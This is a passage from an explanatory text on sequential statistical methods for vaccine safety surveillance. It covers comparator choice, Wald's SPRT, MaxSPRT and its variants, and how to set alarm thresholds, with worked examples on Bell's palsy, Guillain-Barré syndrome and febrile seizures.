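In a self-controlled design, each person who has the event serves as their own comparator. *Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs* (Nieminen, 2017) applied one to Finnish hospital records of febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. The risk window was days 0 to 13 and the comparison window was days 14 to 41. Because the risk window covered 14 of the 42 days, a seizure would have a 1/3 chance of falling in it if the vaccine had no effect. The test signaled when the estimated relative risk was 1.59, which corresponds to 44% of the seizures falling in the risk window.

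Anything about a person that stays the same during the six weeks, such as sex, genes or a chronic disease, affects both windows equally and cancels out. This is useful where almost everyone is vaccinated, because the few who aren't may be unusual in ways missing from the records. The analysis needs data only on people who had the event.

Comparing different periods for the same person does not remove influences that change within weeks. If a vaccination campaign takes place just before the winter virus season, the comparison windows fall when fevers are more common, and the extra seizures in those windows could hide a risk from the vaccine. Comparing different people on the same calendar day avoids this problem but does not remove the effect of differences between those people.

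Investigators must also allow time for the comparison window. A child whose records end after day 20 has completed the risk window but only 7 of the 28 comparison days, so the null probability for that child is 14/21, or 2/3. Using 1/3, the value for a child with complete records, would make a harmless vaccine look dangerous. In Nieminen's simulations, badly chosen windows also reduced the test's power.

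### One vaccine, several answers

By November 2021 the Datalink had recorded 483,053 doses of the Janssen vaccine. Hanson and colleagues compared the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome in the 21 days after vaccination with rates from several sources.

| Comparator | Rate after the Janssen vaccine divided by the comparator's rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen recipients 22–42 days after vaccination, same calendar day | 6.0 | 0.8 to 148 |
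| Unvaccinated people, same calendar day | 10.6 | 5.2 to 20.2 |
| Historical rate of 2 per 100,000 person-years | 16 | 7 to 31 |
| Recipients of mRNA vaccines in the same risk window | 20.6 | 6.9 to 64.7 |

The protocol made the first comparison the primary one because it had the least risk of bias, but it never produced a signal. Almost two-thirds of the doses had been given within seven weeks, so few comparators were available. The historical comparison found nine confirmed cases when 0.56 were expected. It did not adjust for age or sex, but ordinary differences in these could not easily explain a ratio of 16. Reports to VAERS also suggested an increased risk. The comparisons with more potential for bias were more informative here because the increase in risk was large and the cases were few. If a vaccine raised the risk by 30%, the same biases could explain the whole result.

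### What investigators choose in practice

Historical rates are the most common comparator. In their 2025 review of 18 rapid cycle studies, Gandhi and colleagues found that 14 used historical rates, 8 used concurrent comparators and 2 used a self-controlled design. Six studies used more than one comparator. Ten studies tested weekly and five tested monthly.

The 18 studies had limited control of confounding, meaning differences between the groups that affect the risk of the event. Ten divided people into groups by characteristics such as age and sex, a few used other adjustments, and five specified no method. Sixteen took account of age and fourteen of sex, but only one considered other illnesses. The share that addressed confounding, 13 of 18 (72%), was close to the 75% reported in an earlier review, *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records*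 (Leite, 2018).

Gandhi and colleagues recommend concurrent comparators where feasible, and historical rates for rare events early in a program. They found no such studies led by industry and encourage vaccine makers to consider running them. They work for Pfizer, which makes one of the COVID-19 vaccines that these programs monitored, so their recommendations may reflect that interest. But their advice on comparators fits the Janssen results.

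One of the studies in their review monitored Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination among older Americans in the 2017–2018 season. It tested the data each week against rates from the five previous seasons, then evaluated the result with a self-controlled analysis. Only six of the 18 studies included any such follow-up evaluation.

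## Calculating the test: from Wald's ratio test to MaxSPRT

Once investigators have a comparator, each look gives them an observed count and an expected one. Suppose the network monitoring Bell's palsy expects 2 cases by a given week and finds 7. It needs a score for how strongly those counts support an added risk, and a threshold that the score will rarely cross if the vaccine is harmless, even after hundreds of looks. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the first general method of this kind during the Second World War.

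### Wald's test of one risk against another

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares the null hypothesis that the relative risk is 1 with the alternative that it equals a specific value r, such as 2, which investigators fix beforehand. At each look at the data, they calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the relative risk is r, divided by the probability if it is 1.

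Let m be the expected count and c the observed count. Under the Poisson distribution, the two probabilities are e^(−rm)(rm)^c/c! and e^(−m)m^c/c!. Most of the terms cancel, and the ratio is r^c × e^(−(r−1)m). Its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio or LLR, is easier to work with:

LLR = c ln r − (r − 1)m.

This is a running score. Each observed case adds ln r, and each case expected without any added risk subtracts r − 1. With r = 2, an observed case adds 0.693 and an expected case subtracts 1, so seven observed cases when two were expected give a score of 7 × 0.693 − 2 = 2.85.

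Wald gave the likelihood ratio an upper boundary A and a lower boundary B:

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α),

where α is the type I error and β is the chance of missing a risk of size r, or 1 minus the power. For a type I error of 5% and a power of 90%, A is 18 and B is 0.105. On the logarithmic scale, these are 2.89 and −2.25. Investigators signal if the score reaches 2.89, stop and accept the null hypothesis if it falls to −2.25, and keep collecting data in between. Seven cases against an expected two fall just short of a signal.

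The proof that these boundaries limit the errors is short. Consider every possible sequence of data that ends in a signal. In each one the likelihood ratio has reached A, so the sequence is at least A times as probable when the relative risk is r as when it is 1. Adding up all such sequences gives

P(signal if the relative risk is r) ≥ A × P(signal if the relative risk is 1).

The left side cannot exceed 1, so the type I error cannot exceed 1/A. By the same reasoning at the lower boundary, the chance of accepting the null hypothesis when the relative risk is r cannot exceed B. In the example these limits are 5.6% and 10.5%, close to the intended 5% and 10%. The actual type I error is lower than its limit because a new case usually pushes the score past the upper boundary rather than exactly onto it.

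The sum includes sequences of every length, so the limits hold however often investigators look. Wald also proved that the test is certain to end. According to Nieminen, Wald and Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average to decide between two exact hypotheses.

### The trouble with fixing the risk in advance

The Vaccine Safety Datalink's pilot on old records used Wald's test. The test's weakness here is that it requires choosing r, and nobody monitoring a new vaccine knows how large an undiscovered risk would be. The table shows how much the choice of r affects the results, using the boundaries above.

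| Relative risk fixed as the alternative (r) | Score for 7 cases when 2 are expected | Fewest cases that can produce a signal | True relative risk above which the score tends to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 16 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 5 | 1.44 |
| 3.5 | 3.77 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −1.88 | 2 | 3.91 |

Suppose investigators worry about a catastrophic harm and choose r = 10. If the vaccine actually triples the risk, 3 cases occur on average for each one expected. Those 3 cases add 3 × 2.30 = 6.9 to the score and the expected case subtracts 9, so the score tends to fall. It falls because a relative risk of 10 fits the data even worse than a relative risk of 1 does. The chance of a signal is only 24%, and the rest of the time the investigators would stop and accept that the vaccine adds no risk.

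A less extreme alternative can fail in the same way. In Nieminen's example, the alternative is 2 and the true relative risk is 1.4, just below the 1.44 at which the score begins to rise on average. The chance of a signal is then less than 40%.

Choosing a small r avoids missing small risks but delays the discovery of large ones. In another of Nieminen's examples, r is 1.2 and the true relative risk is 6. Each case adds 0.18 to the score, since a case is only slightly more probable at a relative risk of 1.2 than at 1. The signal comes after about 20 cases on average, whereas with r = 6 it would usually have come by the fourth case.

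### Letting the data choose the risk

Researchers working with the Datalink solved this problem with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in full in 2011. At each look, the analyst uses whichever value of r, from 1 upwards, gives the highest score. The slope of c ln r − (r − 1)m with respect to r is c/r − m, which is zero when r = c/m. The best-fitting relative risk is therefore just the observed count divided by the expected one. Substituting it into Wald's score gives

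LLR = m − c + c ln(c/m) when c is greater than m, and zero otherwise.

With 2 expected cases, 6 observed cases give 2 − 6 + 6 ln 3 = 2.59, and 7 give 2 − 7 + 7 ln 3.5 = 3.77. The second figure matches the table's 3.5 row because 7/2 = 3.5.

The score can never fall below zero, since the analyst can always choose r = 1, so a lower boundary would be useless. Investigators therefore set an upper limit T in advance, measured in expected cases, and stop without a signal when m reaches it. The threshold for a signal, or critical value, depends on T. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, list critical values for a type I error of 5%. The value is 3.297 if monitoring ends at 5 expected cases and 3.628 if it ends at 20. Under either plan, 6 cases against an expected 2 would not produce a signal, but 7 would. With a limit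 of 50 expected cases, the critical value would be 3.820 and a signal would require 8 cases.

Suppose the network plans to monitor a million vaccinated people. The normal rate is 2 cases per 100,000 people in six weeks, so T = 20. Each week another 25,000 people complete their six-week risk window, which adds 0.5 to the expected count.

| Week | Expected cases so far | Observed cases so far | LLR | Cases needed for a signal |
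|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.30 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.58 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 2.59 | 7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.75 | 8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 8 | 2.85 | 9 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 10 | 4.00 | 10 |

The network signals in week 7. The score fell in weeks 3 and 5 because no new cases arrived while the expected count kept growing. In week 8, with 4 cases expected, the network would have needed 11 cases to signal, compared with 9 for the single test after 200,000 people described earlier. The threshold is two cases higher because the network can look at the data at any time.

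Scores from real data behave the same way. In the Menactra study by Lieu and colleagues, the first case of thrombocytopenia raised the score to 1.58 in week 12. No second case followed that year, and by week 52 the score had fallen to 0.63, against a critical value of 2.86. When the team applied the test retrospectively to RotaShield, with a limit of 5 expected cases, the score passed 3.3 after the 16th week.

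One MaxSPRT plan can detect a wide range of risks. For T = 20, Kulldorff and Silva calculate a power of 45% if the true relative risk is 1.5, 92% if it is 2, and nearly 100% if it is 3 or 4. For relative risks of 2, 3 and 4, signals that occur come on average after 7.0, 2.7 and 1.4 expected cases. In the Bell's palsy network, those figures correspond to about 350,000, 130,000 and 70,000 vaccinated people. Wald's test would be faster if the investigator guessed the true risk accurately.

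An early trial tested MaxSPRT on drugs whose risks were already known, using insurance records from about eight million people. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that the method found the known harms of four of the five drugs and produced no signal for either of two allergy medicines included as negative controls. The trial was retrospective, and two negative controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

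Some programs don't want a signal for a very small excess. In *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*, Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues describe a test margin, which changes the null hypothesis from "no higher than the historical rate" to "no more than a stated percentage higher". With a margin of 25%, the network would replace its 2 expected cases with 2.5. Seven observed cases would then score 2.71 instead of 3.77, too low for a signal.

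### Why Wald's boundary no longer holds

Applying Wald's limit on the type I error, 1/A, to MaxSPRT would give a threshold of ln(1/0.05) = 3.00, which is too low for most programs. Kulldorff and Silva's exact critical value is 2.96 for a program that ends at 1.5 expected cases and 3.05 for one that ends at 2. A threshold of 3.00 therefore keeps the type I error within 5% only in programs that end before 2 cases are expected.

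The proof assumes that the total probability of a signal under the alternative cannot exceed 1. This is true of any single alternative, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. The proof fails for MaxSPRT because MaxSPRT uses a different alternative for each outcome, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. With 2 expected cases, for example, the highest probabilities of observing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cases under any relative risk of 1 or more are 0.14, 0.27, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20. These add up to 1.10, and the total grows without limit as higher counts are included.

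A longer program also needs a higher threshold. The critical value rises from 3.63 at 20 expected cases to 3.95 at 100 and 4.32 at 1,000. When cases are plentiful and exceed the expected number, the MaxSPRT score is close to z²/2, so it will eventually cross any fixed threshold for the same reason that z does. The upper limit T therefore has to be set before monitoring starts.

### How to find the exact critical value

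Since Wald's shortcut is unavailable, statisticians calculate the type I error for a trial threshold and adjust the threshold until the error is 5%. Kulldorff and Silva simplify the calculation using the fact that the score can only fall between cases, so it can cross the threshold only when a case occurs. Any threshold therefore sets a deadline for each case, and a signal occurs when a case arrives before its deadline.

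For the Bell's palsy network, with its critical value of 3.628, the first case produces a signal if it occurs within about the first 490 people, the second if it occurs within the first 6,400, and the third within the first 18,600. If the vaccine is harmless, the chance of a signal at the first case is 1 − e^(−0.0099), or 0.98%. The second case adds 0.64%, counting only sequences in which the first case didn't produce a signal. The third adds 0.45%, and so on up to the 34 cases needed for a signal at the limit of 20 expected cases, for a total of 5%.

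The computer finds the threshold by repeated halving. Kulldorff and Silva start with a range from 0 to 50 and test the midpoint, 25. If the type I error is too low, the threshold is in the lower half of the range, and if it is too high, in the upper half. The program keeps halving until it reaches the desired precision. *Exact Sequential Analysis for Poisson and Binomial Data* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2026) documents the free software that does this.

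The first three deadlines in the example account for 2.1 of the 5 percentage points of type I error, although they cover less than 2% of the planned surveillance. MaxSPRT therefore signals quite readily very early in surveillance, on very few cases. Investigators who think this unwise can require a minimum number of cases before a signal or spread the type I error differently over time.

These critical values also assume a test after every case. Suppose the third case of Bell's palsy occurs when 0.36 cases are expected. A network that tested immediately would get a score of 3.72 and signal, while one that waited until the end of the week, when 0.5 cases are expected, would get 2.88 and continue monitoring. Weekly testing therefore makes the actual type I error somewhat lower than 5%, and the software can calculate a lower critical value for a given testing schedule.

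Simulation is another way to find the threshold. The computer simulates many monitoring programs for a harmless vaccine, records the highest score each one reaches, and takes the value that only 5% of them exceed. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* uses simulation because it is easier to understand and to extend to other models, including ones that correct for bias. The threshold varies slightly between sets of simulations, but more runs reduce the variation.

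### The binomial version

The Poisson score needs an expected count, but in a matched or self-controlled design, investigators instead know the expected share of cases in the vaccinated group or the risk window. If the vaccine adds no risk, each case has a probability of 1/(1 + z) of falling in that group or window, where the matching ratio z is the amount of comparison time per unit of risk time. The ratio is 1 when each vaccinated person has one matched control, or when the risk and comparison windows are the same length.

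Suppose c of n cases fall in the risk window. The best-fitting probability is then c/n, which corresponds to a relative risk of zc/(n − c). Comparing it with the null probability gives

LLR = c ln[(c/n)(1 + z)] + (n − c) ln[((n − c)/n)(1 + z)/z]

when the estimated relative risk is above 1, and zero otherwise. Each bracket is the observed share of cases divided by the share expected under the null hypothesis. The upper limit is now the total number of cases in both windows.

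In Nieminen's Finnish study of febrile seizures after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, the comparison window was twice as long as the risk window, so z = 2. Monitoring could continue to 380 seizures, which gave a critical value of 3.78. At the 149th seizure, 66 had fallen in the risk window and 83 in the comparison window:

LLR = 66 ln(0.443 × 3) + 83 ln(0.557 × 1.5) = 18.77 − 14.91 = 3.85 (from unrounded shares).

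That was a signal, with an estimated relative risk of 2 × 66/83 = 1.59. One fewer seizure in the risk window would have left the score at 3.57. Nieminen kept counting after the signal, which a real program would not do, and the score continued to rise. This fits the known link between the vaccine and febrile seizures.

The same method also signaled for a pneumococcal vaccine, when 29 of 56 seizures had fallen in the risk window. The score was 4.03, above the critical value of 3.68, and the estimated relative risk was 2.15. But as more seizures accumulated, the estimate declined and the score ended below the critical value. Nieminen calls this result inconclusive and suggests that a 14-day risk window was probably too long, since the suspected effect occurs within a day of vaccination.

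In a matched comparison, a few cases can raise or lower the score sharply. When Lieu and colleagues compared facial paralysis in vaccinated adolescents and matched controls, the first three cases were all in the vaccinated group. By week 14, the score had reached 2.08, below the critical value of 2.89. Two weeks later, one case in the control group cut it to 0.52. By week 44, each group had four cases and the score was zero.

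With so few cases, it is possible to work out the type I error by hand. The team planned to end its matched analysis of Guillain-Barré syndrome at 10 cases in the two groups combined. The critical value was 2.77, and a signal required a higher score. Four vaccinated cases and no controls score exactly 4 ln 2, or 2.77, which is not enough. Only two sequences of events can produce a signal within 10 cases:

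- The first five cases are all vaccinated. If the vaccine is harmless, the chance of this is (1/2)^5, or 3.1%.
- Eight of the first nine cases are vaccinated, and the one control is among the first five. There are five such orders, so the chance is 5 × (1/2)^9, or 1.0%.

The type I error is therefore 4.1%. The investigators couldn't bring it closer to 5%, because counting four out of four as a signal would raise it above 6%. For larger limits, Nieminen uses a computer to follow every possible split of the cases, one case at a time, and add up the probabilities of those that end in a signal.

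The standard formula assumes that z is the same for every case, which is wrong if some children's records end before the comparison window does or if the number of matched controls varies. Silva and Kulldorff's software can calculate the test with a different z for each case.

### When the historical rate is itself uncertain

The Poisson version ignores the uncertainty in the historical rate. If a network bases that rate on 20 past cases, the typical error is about 1/√20, or 22%.

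The size of the problem depends on the number of past cases, H, and the upper limit on surveillance, T, measured in expected cases. A typical relative error of 1/√H in the rate changes the expected count at the end of surveillance by T/√H. Because z is the surplus divided by √T, the error shifts the final z by √(T/H). This shift is 1 when H equals T and 0.45 when H is five times T.

Lingling Li and Kulldorff studied this problem by simulation in 2010 and found, according to Silva and Kulldorff, that investigators can ignore the uncertainty if there are at least five times as many past cases as the upper limit T. For the Bell's palsy network, with T = 20, that means at least 100 past cases. Finding them at the normal rate would take about 575,000 person-years of records, and a network of 12 million people has more than enough. Finding 100 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, at 1.4 per 100,000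 person-years, would take about 7 million person-years, and a study limited to a narrow age group could easily fall short.

When there are too few past cases, Li and Kulldorff's conditional MaxSPRT allows for chance variation in both periods. Suppose the historical records contain H cases, the surveillance data contain c, and q is the person-time under surveillance divided by the historical person-time. The score is

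LLR = H ln[H(1 + q)/(H + c)] + c ln[c(1 + q)/(q(H + c))]

when c/H is greater than q, and zero otherwise. This is the binomial score with the past cases as the comparison group and z = 1/q. If the vaccine adds no risk, the H + c cases should divide between the two periods in proportion to their person-time.

Suppose again that there are 7 cases when the historical rate predicts 2. If that rate is known exactly, the score is 3.77. The conditional score is 3.65 if the rate came from 100 past cases and 2.85 if it came from only 10. With 10 past cases, the true expected count could plausibly be 3 instead of 2, so a count of 7 is less surprising.

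The conditional test's score has the same form as the binomial test's, but the test needs its own critical values because the historical cases are all present from the first look, while the vaccinated cases and their person-time accumulate. Li and Kulldorff found these values by simulation, and a precise answer could take 10 million runs. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gave an exact calculation for both continuous and periodic testing.

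The computing time for the exact method grows exponentially with the maximum number of surveillance cases, so Silva and Kulldorff recommend it only when that maximum is small, such as 10. For longer programs, they offer two faster approximations. When there are few past cases, they recommend the one that may set the critical value slightly too high, which makes false alarms rarer than intended. When there are about 50 or more, they recommend the other, which may set the critical value slightly too low.

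## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding when to stop

The critical value of 3.628 in the Bell's palsy example follows from four choices, any of which investigators can change: a total type I error of 5%, an upper limit of 20 expected cases, testing after every case, and allowing a signal on the first case. In that network each expected case corresponds to 50,000 vaccinated people, so investigators can easily convert a delay in the signal into a number of people exposed.

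### How much error to allow, and when to spend it

Most programs allow a total type I error of 5%. A stricter limit delays signals, especially when the increase in risk is small. In Wald's test, cutting the type I error from 5% to 1% multiplies the upper boundary by five, which adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the score needed for a signal. If the vaccine doubles the risk and the test uses r = 2, the score rises by an average of 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.39 per expected case, so gaining the extra 1.61 takes about 4.2 expected cases, or 210,000 more vaccinated people. If the vaccine triples the risk and the test uses r = 3, the score rises by an average of 1.30 per expected case, and the delay is about 62,000 people.

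Whether 5% is the right alpha depends on the consequences of a false alarm. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, Li, Stewart and Rose, who worked at the CDC, point out that the custom of fixing only the type I error rate assumes that false alarms are far worse than missed harms. They consider missed harms just as important in vaccine safety, especially for rare and serious illnesses. A signal that leads only to a check of the records takes some staff time, while one that halts a vaccination program can lead to deaths. So a program should probably decide how it will respond to a signal before it sets alpha.

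Investigators also decide how quickly to use up the total. A common family of alpha-spending plans allows a cumulative error of

α(t) = α × t^ρ,

where t is the fraction of the planned surveillance completed so far. Maro, Fireman and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential and SequentialDesign*, a workshop on surveillance methods, give 0.5, 1 and 2 as possible values of ρ. With a total of 5%, these produce the following allowances.

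| Share of planned surveillance | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.58% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 2.50% | 1.25% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 3.54% | 2.50% | 1.25% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the Bell's palsy network first looks after four weeks, when the expected count is 2 out of the planned 20. A signal would require seven cases with ρ = 0.5 or ρ = 1, and nine with ρ = 2. To get the shortest expected time to signal, Maro and colleagues assume a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, as it does with ρ = 0.5. MaxSPRT's constant critical value uses up type I error even faster at the very beginning, with 2.1 percentage points gone in the first 2% of surveillance, where ρ = 0.5 would allow 0.7.

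### How long to monitor

A higher upper limit allows more time to detect a small risk. The table uses exact calculations by Kulldorff and Silva for MaxSPRT with a type I error of 5%. The last two columns give the average expected count at the time of a signal.

| Upper limit (expected cases) | Critical value | Power, relative risk 1.5 | Power, relative risk 2 | Time to signal, relative risk 2 | Time to signal, relative risk 3 |
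|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.30 | 19% | 45% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 28% | 69% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 45% | 92% | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 3.82 | 80% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98% | 100% | 9.3 | 2.9 |

Raising the limit from 20 to 100 more than doubles the power to detect a relative risk of 1.5. The higher critical value delays the average signal for a tripled risk by only a quarter of an expected case, or about 12,500 people. (The short programs look fast in the last two columns because the averages include only programs that signal, and a short program has to signal early or not at all.)

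Kulldorff and Silva therefore treat the final length of surveillance as less important than power and time to signal. A clinical trial has to recruit and pay for every extra patient, but a surveillance system that is already running can continue for another year at little cost. However, errors in the expected rate matter more as cases accumulate, and there may not be enough vaccinated people to reach a high limit. An upper limit of 100 expected cases of Bell's palsy requires 5 million vaccinated people. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, at 1.4 cases per 100,000 person-years and a 42-day window, even a limit of 20 requires more than 12 million.

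In practice, investigators guess how many cases they will see. Li and colleagues describe a flu vaccine study that set the limit 20% above the largest number of events in previous years. They regard such choices as partly arbitrary. More than three-quarters of the studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed covered two years or less.

### How often to look

Investigators can recover the power they lose through frequent testing by monitoring for longer. Maro and colleagues calculated what this requires when comparing two drugs with one matched control per user. Every design in the table has a type I error of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk. The case counts include both groups.

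| Number of tests | Maximum number of cases | Average number of cases at a signal |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 78 | 78 |
| Two | 84 | 57.5 |
| Four | 92 | 50.4 |
| After every case | 112 | 44.2 |

Testing after every case detects the doubled risk with 43% fewer cases on average than a single test. If the drug is harmless, the program has to continue until it has 44% more cases than the single test needs. This tradeoff suits regulators but not trial sponsors, which is why the two fields have different practices.

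Silva and Kulldorff (2015), in *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, prove the stronger result that for any group sequential design, there is a uniformly better continuous design. A group sequential design tests at a limited number of planned looks, while a continuous design can test whenever an event occurs. Suppose the Bell's palsy network plans one test after 200,000 people, with a threshold of nine cases, and the ninth case occurs after 120,000. The count can't go down, so the planned test is certain to signal. Signaling at the ninth case therefore leaves the type I error and power unchanged and gives the warning 80,000 people sooner. Silva and Kulldorff conclude that programs should obtain data as often as possible and test every new batch without waiting for more.

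The proof assumes that counted cases are never removed, so Silva and Maro's warning about revised health records applies here too. Investigators also have to match the threshold to the looks they actually make. Li and colleagues simulated testing ten times, after every 50,000 doses, using MaxSPRT critical values meant for a test after every case. The false alarm rate for a harmless vaccine was between 0.6% and 1.6% instead of 5%. Maro and colleagues call this "alpha wasting", and the remedy is software that carries the unused error probability forward to later looks.

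Sequential monitoring can also fail when data arrive in large batches. A Sentinel pilot compared rates of angioedema, a sudden swelling beneath the skin, between people starting ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure or other conditions and people starting beta-blockers. The plan specified ρ = 0.5, at least 5 cases before the first test and a maximum of 112 cases. The first monitoring period alone contained 453 cases in the matched groups, four times the maximum, so sequential testing was no longer possible. As expected from earlier research, the rate was about three times as high with ACE inhibitors as with beta-blockers.

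Starting late also delays the signal. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that if the Bell's palsy network can't begin testing until the expected count reaches 3, at 150,000 people, it will detect a quadrupled risk after an average of about 160,000 people instead of 70,000. They advise against delaying on purpose. If a delay is unavoidable, the network should lower its critical value from 3.63 to 2.85, because it has skipped the early tests that could have caused a false alarm.

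Group designs are still useful when each test is a regression, a model that estimates the vaccine's effect while adjusting for several characteristics at once. Exact thresholds are available for simple counts, but for regression, Silva and Kulldorff's (2026) software *Sequential* relies on simulation and approximations. Nelson, Klein and Jackson (2013), in *Adapting Group Sequential Methods to Observational Postlicensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, brought the group approach from clinical trials to the Vaccine Safety Datalink. They monitored DTaP-IPV-Hib, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio and the bacterium Hib. They tested each outcome 11 times between September 2008 and January 2011, each time comparing how well Poisson models with and without a vaccine effect fitted the data. The 149,337 vaccinated children showed no increased risk of any outcome, from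 fever to meningitis, compared with earlier recipients of other vaccines containing DTaP.

### Requiring a few cases first

A single early case is enough for a signal under the standard plan, but few investigators would want to act on one. Some programs used to ignore signals based on fewer than two or three cases but kept the usual critical value, which lowered the type I error below 5% with no benefit. Kulldorff and Silva instead recalculated the critical value for each minimum number of cases. The figures below are for an upper limit of 20 expected cases.

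| Minimum cases before a signal | Critical value | Power, relative risk 1.5 | Power, relative risk 2 | Time to signal, relative risk 2 | Time to signal, relative risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 | 45% | 92.1% | 6.96 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 49% | 93.6% | 6.62 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 53% | 94.8% | 6.57 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 56% | 95.7% | 6.96 | 2.51 |

Raising the minimum number of cases required for a signal from one to three increases the power and shortens the average wait for a signal, for both a doubled and a quadrupled risk. The network gives up its very early signals, which are often false, and the type I error this avoids lets it use a lower critical value later. When the expected count is 4.5, for example, a network with a minimum of four cases can signal at 11 cases instead of 12.

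The best minimum number of cases to require before an alarm depends on the true relative risk, which is unknown. Among designs with 95% power to detect a relative risk of 1.5, the wait is shortest with a minimum of six cases if the true relative risk is 2, three if it is 3, and two if it is 4. Kulldorff and Silva suggest four as a general rule. Requiring a minimum delays the detection of very large risks only slightly. For a tenfold risk, they calculate that a minimum of three cases lengthens the average wait from 0.28 to 0.33 expected cases, or about 2,500 people.

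In the 2010–2011 flu season records that Li and colleagues reanalyzed, requiring at least four cases before signaling would have brought the signal a week earlier. The Datalink was monitoring febrile seizures in young children after flu vaccination, with a critical value of 3.47 for an upper limit of 10. In week 12 there were 9 seizures against an expected 3.4, a score of 3.22. The signal came in week 13, after 88,592 doses, when the count had reached 15. With the four-case minimum, the critical value would have been 2.92, low enough for a signal in week 12, after 72,542 doses.

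### When monitoring ends without a signal

Kulldorff and Silva say that a program rejects the alternative hypothesis if it reaches its upper limit without a signal, but that wording is too strong for many programs. The Bell's palsy network needs 34 cases to signal when the expected count reaches 20. If it ends with 33, it stops without a signal even though the estimated relative risk is 1.65. In a single test planned for that moment, a harmless vaccine would produce a count this high only about 0.5% of the time. The network also has a 55% chance of missing a vaccine that raises the risk by half, which would cause about ten extra cases among a million people by the time monitoring ends.

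When an illness is rarer, the absence of a signal is even weaker evidence that a vaccine is safe. In *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink*, Leite, Thomas and Andrews (2017) tested MaxSPRT on British general practice records covering about 7% of the population. They looked for Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination in people aged 65 and over. The records for the 2013–2014 season contained 533,110 doses, but the expected number of cases was only 1.89. The test produced no signal, but it had only a 25% chance of detecting a doubled risk. Requiring at least four cases for a signal raised that chance to 33%. The lack of a signal was better evidence against a large risk, because the power to detect a fivefold increase was 91%.

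Leite and colleagues also tested a known harm, febrile seizures after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. With 28,249 doses and 11.3 expected seizures, the Poisson version of MaxSPRT produced a signal, but the binomial version, which compared different periods after vaccination, fell just short of the signal threshold.

When monitoring ends without a signal, investigators can still report which levels of risk the data make unlikely. In the Menactra study, Lieu and colleagues expected 0.18 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and observed none. If the true relative risk were 17, the expected count would be about 3, and the probability of seeing no cases would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The data therefore made a relative risk above 17 unlikely but could not rule out almost any lower value.

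Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out. The 11 sequential tests by Nelson and colleagues combined infants under one with 1- to 2-year-olds and showed no increase in fever that led to medical care. The researchers then analyzed each age group separately, as their protocol required. Such fever was 1.83 times as common in vaccinated 1- to 2-year-olds as in the historical comparators (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.50), but 0.83 times as common in vaccinated infants under one.

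Investigators who reach the limit with a suspicious count, such as 33 events against 20 expected, will want to continue. Under MaxSPRT they can't just raise the limit to 50 expected events, because that would have required a higher critical value from the first day. The research network OHDSI (2024), which introduces its own Bayesian method, calls this need for a fixed plan "very inconvenient", and several kinds of test avoid it.

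### Betting against the null hypothesis

An anytime-valid test controls type I error however often investigators look at the data and whenever they stop. Such a test can be thought of as a series of bets. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (Zampieri, 2025) applies this approach to monitoring clinical trials.

A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets each week that the vaccine doubles the risk of Bell's palsy. The payoff is Wald's likelihood ratio. Each case doubles the gambler's money, and each expected case multiplies it by e^(−1), or 0.37. In a week with an expected count of 0.5, the money is multiplied by 0.61 if no case occurs, 1.21 if one occurs and 2.43 if two occur. If the vaccine does not change the risk, the bets are fair because the average multiplier is 1. The average of 2^k over a Poisson count k with mean 0.5 is e^(0.5), which cancels the factor e^(−0.5).

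Statisticians call the gambler's wealth a test martingale. It starts at 1, can never become negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value after the next bet always equals its present value. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose the gambler decides to quit on reaching $20, or at some final date if that never happens. The bets are fair, so the average wealth on quitting is still $1. If the chance of reaching $20 is p, those successes alone contribute at least 20p to the average. Therefore 20p cannot exceed 1, and p is at most 5%. The final date can be as distant as one likes. (Wald's own limit on the type I error is the same result for a single likelihood ratio.)

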